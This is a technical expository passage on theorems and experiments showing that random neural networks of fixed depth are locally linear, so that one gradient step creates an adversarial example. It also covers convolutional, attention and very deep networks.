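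At every depth, the average successful η and the average length of the gradient stayed roughly constant as d and k varied, so the step again became shorter relative to the input as d grew. For large enough d and k, the search succeeded on all samples at every depth. However, the sizes needed appeared to grow with the number of layers, starting at about 50 for networks with one hidden layer.

A rough count for a step in a random direction suggests why deeper networks need more dimensions. A sideways step of length 1 from an input of norm √d changes the input's direction by about 1/√d radians. A wide random ReLU layer passes a small angle on almost unchanged, so a fraction of about 1/(π√d) of the units switches in every hidden layer. The resulting changes to the gradient point in unrelated directions, so their squares add up. The gradient changes, as a fraction of its length, by about

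√(2ℓ/(π√d)).

With d = 10,000, the change is 8% for one hidden layer, as in the earlier count, and 20% for six. With d = 50, it is about 30% for one hidden layer and 70% for six. By this estimate, d has to grow as the square of the depth to keep the change constant, so a network with six hidden layers would need about 1,800 inputs to be as close to linear as one with a single hidden layer and 50 inputs.

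The search limit may also have made deeper networks look harder to flip. If every weight has a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer, each hidden layer shortens the typical gradient by a factor of √2 and increases the required η by the same factor. The required η then averages about 1.1 for one hidden layer and 6.4 for six, which is closer to the fixed limit of 20.

These results support the conjecture for networks of moderate depth, but they are only indirect evidence of local linearity. The search followed a single line from each input and did not measure how the gradient changes in other directions.

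### A theorem for any fixed depth

The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues allows the widths to rise and fall from layer to layer. Let d₁, …, d_ℓ be the widths of the hidden layers. Let m be the smallest and M the largest number among these widths and the input dimension d, and let γ again be the acceptable probability of failure. The theorem requires

m ≥ c₁ (log M)^(c₂) log(1/γ).

Under this condition, for any fixed nonzero input x, with probability at least 1 − γ there is a step η∇f(x) that flips the sign of the output and leaves it at least as large in absolute value as before. The length of the step satisfies

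‖η∇f(x)‖/‖x‖ ≤ c₃ √(log(1/γ)/d).

The three constants depend only on the depth ℓ: c₂ = C₂ℓ, c₁ = (C₁ℓ)^(c₂) and c₃ = C₃^ℓ, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers that the theorem leaves unspecified.

If each width is at most a fixed power of every other, log M is at most a constant times log m. The condition then holds once m is large enough, because m grows faster than any power of log m. The widest layer can also grow faster than every power of the narrowest, up to roughly exp(m^(1/c₂)). Within these limits, the perturbation shrinks relative to the input as 1/√d, whatever the hidden widths.

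The proof has the same outline as the two-layer proof, but with more layers it is much harder to show that the gradient changes little in a ball around x.

### Coin flips in place of activation patterns

The random weights affect the gradient at x both directly and by determining which units are on. The two-layer proof dealt with this by splitting each weight vector into a part along x and a part at right angles to x. Bartlett and colleagues use a symmetry that works at any depth. A unit is on when its row of weights has a positive inner product with the incoming signal, so flipping the row's sign would turn the unit off. A Gaussian row and its negative are equally likely, so each unit is on with probability ½. They prove that the gradient at x would have exactly the same distribution if coin flips, independent of each other and of the weights, decided which units are on.

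About half the units in each hidden layer then survive, and the gradient is a product of Gaussian matrices from which the other half have disappeared. Each hidden layer multiplies the typical length by about √½. The gradient is about 0.71 long for one hidden layer, 0.5 for two and 0.125 for six. Bartlett and colleagues prove somewhat weaker bounds, which hold with probability at least 1 − γ:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ 1/2^(ℓ+1) and |f(x)| ≤ c 2^ℓ √log(1/γ).

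The distance to a flip that the gradient predicts does not depend on the depth, even though it seems to grow as 4^ℓ if one divides the second bound by the first. The coin-flip argument also shows that the gradient points in a uniformly random direction, whatever its length. Since f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, the predicted distance |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ is √d times the size of one coordinate of a random unit vector. This behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable and averages 0.8, exactly as for a random linear function.

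The exponential constant c₃ in the theorem therefore comes from bounding the output and the gradient separately. Geuchen and colleagues translated the gradient bound into a scaling with larger weights, where the bound falls by a factor of √2 with every layer. The typical gradient in that scaling does not shrink with depth, so the bound falls only because it is loose.

The uniform direction also helps explain why the theorem needs a fixed depth. Bartlett and colleagues prove that some networks whose depth grows as a power of d are nearly constant over all inputs of a given norm. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at x still gives a flip at a distance of about 0.8, so the gradient must change too quickly for the extrapolation to hold.

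### Splitting the change by layer

When the input moves from x to a nearby point y, some units switch in every hidden layer. Bartlett and colleagues separate these effects by changing the activation pattern one layer at a time. With two hidden layers, the difference between the gradients is

∇f(x) − ∇f(y) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ [D₁(x) − D₁(y)] W₁ + W₃ [D₂(x) − D₂(y)] W₂ D₁(y) W₁.

The bracket in the first term contains only the units that switch in the first hidden layer, and the bracket in the second term only those that switch in the second. If you multiply out both terms, the two products that contain D₂(x) and D₁(y) cancel, and the gradients at x and y remain.

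A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ such terms. In the term for layer j, the matrices to the left of the bracket give the gradient of the output with respect to the outputs of layer j, computed with the activation pattern of x. The bracket selects the units that switch in layer j. The matrices to the right describe how the input affects layer j, computed with the activation pattern of y. The term is small if the switched units account for little of the gradient and the matrices to the right do not stretch vectors much.

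An attacker chooses y after seeing the weights, so these bounds have to hold for every y within some distance R of x. Bartlett and colleagues first need to know where the network maps the ball of radius R around x at each layer.

### How a narrow layer magnifies a perturbation

Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and a first hidden layer of 100 units. Before the ReLUs, the layer's signal is a vector of length about √100 = 10. A step of length 1 in a random direction shifts this vector by about 0.1, or 1% of its length, just as the step itself is 1% of the input's length. The worst step of length 1 shifts it by about 1.1, or 11%, because the layer responds to only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions and an attacker can put the whole perturbation into those 100.

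Bartlett and colleagues express this in terms of the bottleneck layer. For a given layer, this is the narrowest layer before it, counting the input. If layer i has width dᵢ and its bottleneck layer has width bᵢ, every point within R of x lands, in layer i, at a distance of at most

(C log M)^(i/2) × (1 + √(dᵢ/bᵢ)) × R

from the image of x. The image of x has a length of at least √dᵢ/2^i. If one divides the distance by this length, the relative displacement in any layer is at most about R/√m, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the depth. The proof therefore uses the radius

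R = √m/(ℓ log M)^(80ℓ),

which keeps the relative displacement small in every layer. This in turn limits how many units switch, because a unit switches only if its input shifts past zero and few units have inputs close to zero.

The region where the proof guarantees near-linearity therefore depends on the narrowest layer. For a network with a million inputs and a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the norm of the input is 1,000, but R is at most √1,000 ≈ 32, even before dividing by the power of the logarithm. This does not prevent the attack, because the length of the step does not grow with d, while R grows without limit under the theorem's condition.

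### Why the grid goes in the bottleneck layer

Bartlett and colleagues again use a grid and a union bound to cover all points in the ball at once. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the grid's dimension, so it helps to place the grid where the dimension is smallest. The layers after a bottleneck of 100 units depend on the input only through the outputs of those units. A grid in 100 dimensions is therefore enough for these layers, even if the input has 10,000.

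The size of the grid matters because a random matrix can stretch some displacements more than others. For one fixed displacement, the probability is at most p that a layer of n units stretches it by more than

1 + √(log(1/p)/n)

times the typical amount. For a union bound, p has to be smaller than one over the number of grid points. The logarithm of that number is about bA, where b is the dimension of the grid and A stands for logarithmic factors, so the loss in each layer is roughly 1 + √(bA/n).

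For a layer of n = 1,000 units that follows the bottleneck of 100, the loss would be 1 + √(10A) with a grid in the input space, but it is only 1 + √(0.1A) with a grid in the bottleneck layer. Until the next bottleneck begins, every layer is at least as wide as the preceding bottleneck, whose width is b. The ratio b/n therefore never exceeds 1 in these layers, and only logarithmic losses remain.

A network may need several grids. If the input has 10,000 dimensions and the hidden layers have widths of 2,000, 5,000, 500 and 3,000, the first and third hidden layers are narrower than every layer before them. Bartlett and colleagues divide such a network into three segments, which start at the input, the layer of width 2,000 and the layer of width 500, and lay a new grid at the start of each. They prove that the part of the network between one bottleneck and the next stretches vectors by at most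 a power of ℓ log M, for every activation pattern that occurs in the ball. The bounds for the segments can then be multiplied.

The grid spacing is M^(−32ℓ), which is so fine that at most 4b units in any one layer of the segment switch between a point and its nearest grid point, where b is the width of the bottleneck at the start of the segment. The proof for wide two-layer networks had 4d instead of 4b, because there the input itself is the bottleneck.

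### Narrow layers and wide layers

The remaining step is to show that each term in the sum over layers is small. In the term for layer j, let H be the part to the left of the bracket, which is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's outputs. H has a random direction and, with high probability, a length of at most 2^ℓ. The rest of the proof depends on how the width of layer j compares with the width b of its bottleneck layer.

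If the width of layer j is at most b(ℓ log M)^(20ℓ), the proof extends the argument of Daniely and Schacham that few units can switch. A vector in a random direction has only a small part of its length on any small set of coordinates. If 1% of 10,000 units switch, a set chosen independently of H carries about 10% of the vector's length, and the worst possible set carries about 29%. The matrices to the right of the bracket can stretch vectors by a factor of about 1 + √(dⱼ/b), but here that factor is at most a power of ℓ log M. The fraction of switched units is small enough to offset this stretching.

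In a layer much wider than its bottleneck, the stretching factor is too large for this. Bartlett and colleagues instead use cancellation, as Bubeck and colleagues did for wide two-layer networks. The switched units contribute a sum of weight vectors, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of H. The signs of these entries are random, so most of the sum cancels at any one grid point. The grid has only b dimensions, so it has few enough points for a union bound to work. At most 4b units switch between grid points, which has little effect in a layer with many more than b units. The proof is longer than in the two-layer case because the other random matrices in the term also affect the sum.

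Adding up all the terms shows that, for every y within R of x,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (C/log M)^ℓ.

This bound does not shrink to zero as y approaches x, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Local linearity only requires these jumps to be small compared with the gradient, whose length is at least 1/2^(ℓ+1). The jumps are small enough when the depth is fixed and M is large.

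The single-step argument from the two-layer case then completes the proof. The step Bartlett and colleagues write out is a factor of log d longer than the theorem allows. They use this factor to outweigh the unspecified constant in the bound on |f(x)|, but a large enough constant would work equally well.

### Widths close to the input dimension

Bartlett and colleagues place no condition on the ratio of the width k to d, so their theorem also applies to networks with one hidden layer whose width is close to d. Daniely and Schacham and the April 2021 preprint by Bubeck and colleagues had left out this case.

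With one hidden layer, the input is the bottleneck, and the argument for narrow layers applies to every width up to d(log M)^20. At d = 10,000 this limit is about 10^44, so k = d is far below it.

The argument of Bartlett and colleagues works at k = d, where surjectivity fails, because it needs a lower bound on the gradient's length only at x, and the coin flips give this bound for any ratio of widths. Daniely and Schacham needed a separate lower bound at every point along the path. Bartlett and colleagues instead show that too few units switch near x to change the gradient much.

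### A theorem that begins at a width of 10^781

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, describes the condition on widths as "very mild", since it rules out only an exponential gap between layers. This is a fair description of what happens as the widths tend to infinity, but the condition is extremely demanding at any particular size. The proof assumes

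m ≥ (Cℓ log M)^(240ℓ) log(1/γ).

The exponent 240ℓ appears in the preprint, and Bartlett and colleagues left it unchanged in the published version.

The most favourable case has one hidden layer, C = 1, log(1/γ) = 1, and a hidden layer as wide as the input, so that m = M = d. The condition is then d ≥ (log d)^240. For d = 10,000, log d is about 9.2 and the right-hand side is about 10^231. Apart from the trivial cases d = 1 and d = 2, the condition holds only when d is at least about 10^781. With the other assumptions unchanged, this threshold rises to about 10^1,890 for two hidden layers and about 10^7,200 for six.

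Much of this exponent offsets the logarithmic losses in the individual steps. Since m is at least (ℓ log M)^(240ℓ), √m is at least (ℓ log M)^(120ℓ). R is defined by dividing √m by (ℓ log M)^(80ℓ) to keep the displacement small in every layer, so R is at least (ℓ log M)^(40ℓ). The step covers only a small part of that distance.

A proof for one specific depth can apply with far fewer inputs. If the unspecified constants and log(1/γ) are again set to 1, the ReLU theorem in the April 2021 preprint by Bubeck and colleagues needs at least about 2.4 million inputs and a hidden layer of width d log²(d). In their experiments, 50 or so inputs and hidden units were enough.

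With m = M = 50 and C = 1, the condition of Bartlett and colleagues would hold only if the exponent were below 2.9, but it is 240. No one could build a network that satisfies the assumption in their proof. The theorem shows that random networks of any fixed depth become locally linear as their widths grow, but the evidence that one gradient step works for networks of practical size with two to six hidden layers comes from the experiments.

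## Does the result depend on width, activation function or architecture?

For fully connected networks of fixed depth, the width and the activation function hardly matter. Montanari and Wu proved in 2022 that a single gradient step flips the output of such a network with random weights, with no upper limit on the widths and for almost any activation function. Theorists know less about other architectures. The theorems for random convolutional networks are of little use for colour images, which have only three channels, and nobody seems to have proved a comparable theorem for random transformers.

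### Linear along a single line

Montanari and Wu begin with a two-layer network that has Gaussian output weights,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where each aᵢ has variance 1/k and each coordinate of wᵢ has variance 1/d. The attacker moves the input from x to x − s∇f(x) if the output is positive, and to x + s∇f(x) if it is negative. The activation function σ must be continuous and not constant. Its slope must be continuous almost everywhere and may grow no faster than some power of the input. The ReLU meets these conditions, and so does the square function, which the smooth theorem of Bubeck and colleagues excludes because its slope is unbounded.

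Under these conditions, there are multipliers s for which the probability of a flip tends to 1 as d and k tend to infinity, while the step becomes negligible compared with the input. The width k can grow at any rate relative to d, and s can grow arbitrarily slowly.

The proof also shows why s must grow. For constant s, the output at x behaves like √E[σ(Z)²] times a standard Gaussian variable, where Z is itself standard Gaussian and E is the average. The step moves the output towards zero, and possibly past it, by s·E[σ′(Z)²]. For the ReLU both averages are ½, and the probability of a flip is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is smaller in absolute value than the step length. This probability is 68% for length 1, 95% for length 2 and 99.7% for length 3, the same as for a random linear function. No constant length reaches 100%, so the step must lengthen slowly for the probability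 to tend to 1.

The activation function affects the required step length only through the ratio √(E[σ(Z)²]/E[σ′(Z)²]). This ratio is 1 for the ReLU, 0.87 for the square function and 1.15 for the cosine, so replacing the ReLU with either of the other two changes the step length by at most 15%.

The size of the input can matter more. Suppose each unit outputs max(0, t − 1), which is zero until its weighted sum t exceeds 1. If the norm of the input x is far below √d, all the weighted sums are close to zero and every unit outputs zero, so a small perturbation does not change the output. The theorem therefore assumes that the norm of x is of order √d, as does the smooth theorem of Bubeck and colleagues.

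The earlier one-step proofs showed that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction within a ball around x. Montanari and Wu show only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack and allows them to drop the limit on width.

### Three numbers instead of a grid

It is hard to analyse how the network behaves along its gradient because both depend on the same weights. Montanari and Wu handle this with Gaussian conditioning. They fix the few combinations of weights that have already been used and treat the part of the weights orthogonal to these as freshly drawn.

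They start from the split that Bubeck and colleagues had used to bound the gradient's length, in which each weight vector has a part along x and an independent part at right angles to x. If gᵢ = wᵢ·x is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit i, the gradient has the exact form

∇f(x) = αx + βz,

where z is a Gaussian vector at right angles to x, independent of all the gᵢ and aᵢ, and

α = (1/d) Σ aᵢ gᵢ σ′(gᵢ), β² = (1/d) Σ aᵢ² σ′(gᵢ)².

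For the ReLU, α equals f(x)/d. With d = 10,000, the part of the gradient along x is about 0.007 long, while the random part is about 0.7 long.

Montanari and Wu then apply the same technique a second time, to find what happens inside the network after the step. If f(x) is positive, the weighted sum in unit i changes from gᵢ to

(1 − μ) gᵢ − b aᵢ σ′(gᵢ) − c uᵢ,

where the uᵢ are new standard Gaussian numbers, independent of the gᵢ and aᵢ. The three coefficients μ, b and c are the same for every unit.

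In a ReLU network with d = k = 10,000 and a step of length 1, μ is about 0.0001, b is about 1.4 and c is about 0.01. The first term barely shrinks the old value. The second pushes each active unit by about 0.014, in whichever direction lowers the output. The third adds random noise of about 0.01. The pushes add up, so the roughly 5,000 active units lower the output by about 0.7. The noise is almost as large in each unit, but it mostly cancels and changes the output by only about 0.007.

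The coefficients μ, b and c still depend on the weights, so the proof needs an estimate that holds for all their possible values at once. Bubeck and colleagues used a grid with 2d dimensions, and its fineness introduced log k into their bound. Montanari and Wu only have to cover three numbers, however large d and k are. They do this with a uniform central limit theorem, under which all the sums in a family become Gaussian together.

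This version of the central limit theorem gives no rate, so the main result does not say how likely the attack is to succeed at any particular size. A second theorem gives an explicit probability for activations with bounded slope, but the bound is weak. It contains a term of the form

C(d^(−1/4) + k^(−1/4)).

Even with the most favourable constants, where C = 2, this term is 0.4 for d = k = 10,000. With d = k, it falls below 1% only when both exceed about 26 billion. In Bubeck and colleagues' theorem for smooth activations, by contrast, the probability of failure can shrink exponentially in √d if the hidden layer is wide enough.

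### Many layers of any width

The multi-layer theorem makes the same assumptions about the activation function, and the function may differ from layer to layer. The depth is fixed, the weights are independent Gaussians with variance one over the number of inputs to their layer, and every width tends to infinity with d. The theorem doesn't restrict the relative sizes of the widths. For example, the hidden layers could have widths of log d and eᵈ. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues excludes this network, because it requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest.

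As with two layers, there are step sizes, growing arbitrarily slowly, for which the probability of a flip tends to 1 and the relative length of the step tends to 0.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. In every hidden layer, the weighted sums after the step are a combination of three vectors: the old weighted sums, the gradient of the output with respect to those sums, and fresh Gaussian noise. The coefficient of the old sums stays close to 1 and the noise becomes negligible, but the coefficient of the gradient does not vanish. In each layer, the gradient's coefficient is at least a positive constant times its value in the previous layer, plus a random number whose distribution does not depend on the widths. A longer step increases the coefficient in the first layer, so a long enough step outweighs the random numbers and flips the output.

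This generality makes the multi-layer theorem of Montanari and Wu less quantitative. It bounds the length of the step explicitly, but it does not give a step size or dimension at which the attack reaches, say, 95% success. It also does not cover perturbations in other directions. Bartlett and colleagues do state how wide the layers must be for a given probability of failure, even if those widths are impractically large.

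### Why exponential width mattered

Nobody will build a network of exponential width, since even for MNIST digits, with d = 784, a width of eᵈ would be about 10^340. The case still matters because theorists often replace a wide network with its infinite-width limit, which is easier to analyse.

With random weights, this limit is a Gaussian process, because the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian as k grows. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) credits this observation to Neal in 1994. Later work extended it to deep networks and almost all common architectures.

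The covariance between outputs at different inputs, called the kernel, describes the process completely. For a two-layer ReLU network and two inputs of norm √d at an angle θ to each other, it is

K(θ) = (1/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

With d = 10,000, a sideways step of length 1 changes the angle by 0.01. The correlation between the two outputs is then about 0.99995, and they typically differ by about 0.007. The slopes along the 10,000 perpendicular input directions are independent and each about this size, so the gradient has length √10,000 × 0.007 = 0.7, the same as in a network of ordinary width.

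This calculation suggests that infinite width does not protect against adversarial examples. The earlier theorems could not confirm this because they require a width below roughly exp(d^0.24), whereas the Gaussian process appears when the width tends to infinity while d stays fixed. Montanari and Wu found these limits "somewhat puzzling", because they could mean that exponentially wide networks are more robust than narrower ones, although the two are alike in other respects. For example, when two-layer networks are linearised around their initial weights, their error on new data approaches that of the infinite-width kernel once there are more parameters than training samples. Montanari and Wu's theorem resolves the puzzle because it applies to networks of any width and to the Gaussian processes themselves.

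### Adversarial examples without linearity

Geometry alone can also imply that adversarial examples exist. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, and that a classifier gives one answer on half of the sphere and a second answer on the other half. The isoperimetric inequality states that, of all regions covering half of the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within any given distance of it.

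A hemisphere is the region where a linear function without a constant term is positive. Most points are close to its edge, because a point's distance from the dividing plane is the absolute value of a single coordinate, which behaves like a standard Gaussian variable. On a sphere of radius 100, about 95% of points lie within 2 of the edge. The isoperimetric inequality implies that for any other classifier that splits the sphere evenly, at least about 95% of points lie within 2 of a point that gets the opposite answer.

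In this sense, a linear classifier is the most robust of all evenly split classifiers, so nonlinearity can bring the boundary closer to most points but cannot move it further away. The argument also works for uneven splits. If one answer occupies 1% of the sphere, about 95% of all points still lie within a distance of 4 of that region.

If a function is very irregular, its gradient at x might be a poor guide to the nearby point. The isoperimetry argument also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Photographs do not fill a sphere evenly, so the argument does not apply to them directly.

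### A guarantee with the same scaling

Gradient steps and isoperimetry both show that a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's norm is enough to change the sign of the output. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) proved a lower bound of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed input x to an infinitely wide random ReLU network, the nearest point where the output changes sign is, with high probability, at least of order ‖x‖/√d away, again apart from logarithmic factors. The networks can combine fully connected and convolutional layers, pooling (which merges neighbouring positions) and skip connections (which add a layer's output to that of a later layer).

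This guarantees that no attack can succeed within that distance. The distance scales the same way as the size of the attacks because, as in the two-layer case, the output and the steepest slope are both of order 1. Flipping the output's sign therefore requires moving the input a distance of order 1, compared with an input norm of √d.

The proof works directly with the Gaussian process. It fixes the output at x and uses Dudley's theorem, a standard bound on the maximum of a Gaussian process, to limit how far the output can drop towards zero in a small region around x. The constants are loose, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For a fully connected network with d = 10,000, the resulting bound excludes adversarial perturbations with at least 50% probability only up to a Euclidean length of about 0.003, while the linear prediction for the median distance is 0.67.

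The guarantee also weakens when a convolutional network reduces the number of positions before its final layers. A network that goes from 32 × 32 positions to 4 × 4 has a guaranteed distance one eighth that of a network that keeps them all.

The theorem also covers directions chosen without looking at the weights. With d = 10,000 and no reduction in positions, an input can move about 30 units in such a direction, almost a third of its norm, with at least a 50% chance of crossing no boundary. Random networks, like linear functions, are therefore stable under random noise but fragile under adversarial perturbations.

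De Palma and colleagues tested the scaling on random residual networks, which contain skip connections. At each input size, they attacked 200 networks of three residual blocks, using 10 random inputs per network. The median Euclidean distance to an adversarial example stayed about constant as the input dimension d grew, so the relative distance fell as 1/√d. Across the architectures they tried, the results agreed very well with the theory from about 100 input coordinates upwards.

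They also trained networks of the same design to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and to separate two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. Training hardly changed the distance for test images on MNIST, but reduced it to roughly a third on CIFAR-10. The distance at initialisation therefore predicted the order of magnitude fairly well for these small trained networks, although training can make a network easier to fool, as it did on CIFAR-10.

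### Convolutional networks

If the input to a convolutional layer has n positions with d channels each, it has nd coordinates. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so it has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size, and the earlier proofs do not carry over directly.

In 2025, Daniely found a way to use isoperimetry for a fixed input. Applying the same rotation to the channel vector at every position has the same effect on a random first layer as rotating its weights. Gaussian weights have the same distribution after any rotation, so a random network at a fixed input behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated input. The isoperimetric inequality for the set of all rotations then shows that most rotated inputs lie close to one where the output has the opposite sign, provided each sign occurs on a sizeable share of them.

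For odd activation functions (σ(−t) = −σ(t)), this balance is automatic, because reversing the input reverses the output. Only the first layer has to be random, and the remaining layers can have any weights, widths and depth. For ReLU networks, Daniely assumes that every layer is random, that the depth is fixed and that the number of channels in each layer, including the input, is much larger than log(nd). He proves balance by taking several randomly rotated copies of the input. Their representations in the last hidden layer stay a constant distance apart, so a random output layer is unlikely to give them all the same sign.

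These theorems show only that adversarial examples exist, and Daniely gives no algorithm for finding them. The distance within which one is guaranteed depends mainly on the number of channels and can be much larger than necessary. With odd activations, 1,000 channels and 100 positions, the distance for a 95% success probability is up to 34% of the input's norm if all positions hold the same vector, and about 4.5% for a typical random input. By comparison, one over the square root of the number of coordinates is 0.3%.

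In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel closed much of this gap. In their model, the positions form a grid that wraps around at the edges, or a more general structure with the same kind of symmetry. If no input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, one gradient step of constant length flips the output with probability at least 95%. When most coordinates are not close to zero, the step's length is of order 1/√(nd) relative to the input's length, which is essentially the shortest possible.

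The proof again shows that the output is not large, the gradient is not small, and the gradient changes by at most a third of its guaranteed minimum length within the necessary distance. These random convolutional networks are therefore locally linear in every direction, like the fully connected ones.

The new step is a bound on how much a random convolution can stretch a vector. On a grid that wraps around, a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so its matrix splits into small blocks, one for each frequency. Each block acts on at most 2d numbers, and standard estimates for Gaussian matrices apply to it. A union bound extends these estimates to all the blocks. Because there are as many frequencies as positions, this requires the number of channels to exceed a constant times log n.

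The theorem also assumes that the depth is constant, that no layer has more channels than positions, and that the number of channels grows by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next. The activation function must have a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU but includes smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

The condition on channels is hard to meet in practice. One step of the proof fails with probability at most 2nt·exp(−0.005c), where n is the number of positions, t is the number of convolutional layers and c is the smallest number of channels in any layer, including the input. For five layers and 224 × 224 positions, this bound falls below 1% only if c is at least about 3,500, but a colour photograph has three channels, so c is at most three.

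### Residual networks and transformers

No published theorem appears to show that a gradient step flips the output of a random residual network. De Palma and colleagues' guarantee covers networks with skip connections, but it only limits how close an adversarial example can be. In their experiments, attacks succeed at the expected distance.

Daniely's argument for odd activations seems to extend further than he states. It requires a random first layer and a network whose output changes sign when the input does. Skip connections preserve this property, and so do attention layers without biases. (Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token, such as a word or image patch, draw on the others.) Changing the sign of every token leaves the attention scores unchanged, because they depend on products of pairs of tokens. The argument should therefore cover some residual networks and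 transformers that begin with a random linear layer and have no biases, position codes or ReLU-like activations. Standard models have at least one of these three features, and even where the argument applies, it would prove only that adversarial examples exist.

The closest result for attention concerns a much larger change to the input. In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) study a simplified random attention layer that receives n tokens, each a vector of d numbers with norm √d. They alter one token by up to its own norm and measure the relative change in the layer's whole output. In a random fully connected layer, this change is at most of order 1/√n, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. In the attention layer, some alteration produces a change that does not shrink as n grows, provided d is larger than n by a few logarithmic factors.

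The difference comes from the softmax, the function that turns scores into shares of attention. Bombari and Mondelli prove that an altered token can be aligned with many others at once, so that a constant fraction of the tokens shift almost all their attention to it. This is strongly nonlinear, but the change to the token is far larger than the steps in the other theorems. With 100 tokens of 768 numbers each, the input has a norm of 277. The altered token can move by 27.7, which is 10% of that norm, while a step of length 1 is 0.4%. The result also concerns the layer's output vector, not the sign of a final answer. It does not establish whether random transformers are close to linear at the scale of a gradient step.

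### The theorems compared

All the theorems in the table concern random weights and a fixed input.

| Theorem | Depth | Width | Activation | Architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham (2020) | Any fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | ReLU | Fully connected | Many small gradient steps flip the sign |
| De Palma and colleagues (2020) | Any fixed depth | Infinite | ReLU, with extensions to others | Fully connected or convolutional, with pooling and skip connections | No adversarial example much closer than ‖x‖/√d |
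| Bubeck and colleagues (2021) | One hidden layer | Subexponential in d | ReLU, or smooth with bounded slope | Fully connected | One gradient step flips the sign |
| Bartlett and colleagues (2021) | Any fixed depth | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | Fully connected | One gradient step flips the sign |
| Montanari and Wu (2022) | Any fixed depth | All widths tend to infinity, at any rates | Almost any continuous function | Fully connected | One gradient step flips the sign |
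| Daniely (2025), ReLU | Any fixed depth | Channels well above log(nd), no upper limit | ReLU | Convolutional | Adversarial examples exist |
| Daniely (2025), odd activations | Any depth | Any width | Odd functions | Random convolutional first layer, then any layers | Adversarial examples exist |
| Daniely and Mehalel (2026) | Any fixed depth | Channels above a constant times log n, with limited growth between layers | Smooth, excluding the ReLU | Convolutional | One gradient step flips the sign |

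## What happens as networks get deeper?

The one-step theorems so far assume a fixed number of layers while the widths grow. If the depth ℓ grows too, a plain random ReLU network eventually has no adversarial examples, because its output hardly depends on the input. Long before that point, the region where the network is close to linear shrinks roughly as 1/ℓ.

### So deep that every input gets the same answer

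Bartlett and colleagues proved that their main theorem needs some limit on depth. They take a random ReLU network with d inputs and ℓ hidden layers, all of width k, where d is sufficiently large and

ℓ ≥ d³ and (ℓd)^20 ≤ k ≤ exp(√ℓ).

With probability at least 0.9, every two inputs x and y of length 1 satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| / |f(x)| ≤ C √(log(d)/d),

where C is a fixed constant. Once the right-hand side is below 1, all the outputs have the same sign. The network has no biases, so doubling an input doubles its output, and the result extends to nonzero inputs of any length. No perturbation, however long, can flip the sign.

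The probability is only 0.9 because the outputs cluster around a single random number. If that number is close to zero, small differences between outputs can still change the sign.

Nobody could build such a network. For MNIST digits, with d = 784, the conditions require about 480 million layers, each with about 10^231 units. One step of the proof, as written, also holds only if d exceeds about 10 billion.

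### How a ReLU layer changes the angle between two inputs

When two vectors at an angle θ pass through a wide random ReLU layer, the cosine of their new angle θ′ is the two-layer kernel K(θ) from the previous section, divided by its value at θ = 0:

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0. After one, two and three layers the cosine is about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60, or angles of 71, 60 and 53 degrees. The angle is about 29 degrees after 10 layers and about 5 degrees after 100. The angle shrinks because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so any two outputs of a layer point partly in the same direction.

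Small angles shrink much more slowly. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give an approximation under which a very wide layer reduces a small angle by a fraction θ/(3π). Applying this layer after layer gives

θ_ℓ ≈ θ₀ / (1 + ℓθ₀/(3π)),

where θ₀ is the initial angle and θ_ℓ is the angle after ℓ layers. However far apart two inputs start, their angle after many layers is at most about 3π/ℓ. But an initial angle of 0.01, which is a step of length 1 when d = 10,000, is still about 0.009 after 100 layers.

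Bartlett and colleagues extend this convergence to all inputs. They lay a grid over the sphere and show that any two grid points end up within 1/(d√ℓ) of each other in the last hidden layer, while the vectors' lengths stay close to 1. The grid is so fine that the logarithm of the number of points is of order dℓ. By a union bound, the random output layer can enlarge the largest of these distances by a factor of about √(dℓ), so the outputs differ by about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The very large width keeps the random errors in each layer small enough that they do not add up over ℓ layers.

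In networks of ordinary width, these errors accumulate. Jakub and Nica found that a layer of width k typically reduces a small angle between two inputs by a further fraction of about 1/k, so the angle falls exponentially with depth instead of as 1/ℓ. They compared their formula with simulations of 5,000 random networks of width 256, using two inputs at an initial angle of 0.1. After 30 layers, the infinite-width formula gives an angle of 0.076, while theirs gives about 0.068 and matches the simulations much better.

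The angle also varies from one network to the next, which the infinite-width limit does not allow for. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact formula for a related effect. In the infinite-width limit, the units of a layer are independent of each other. At width 64 and depth 8, the squares of two units' values have a covariance of about 0.83, where independent units would have zero. (The variance of each squared value would be 2 in the Gaussian limit.)

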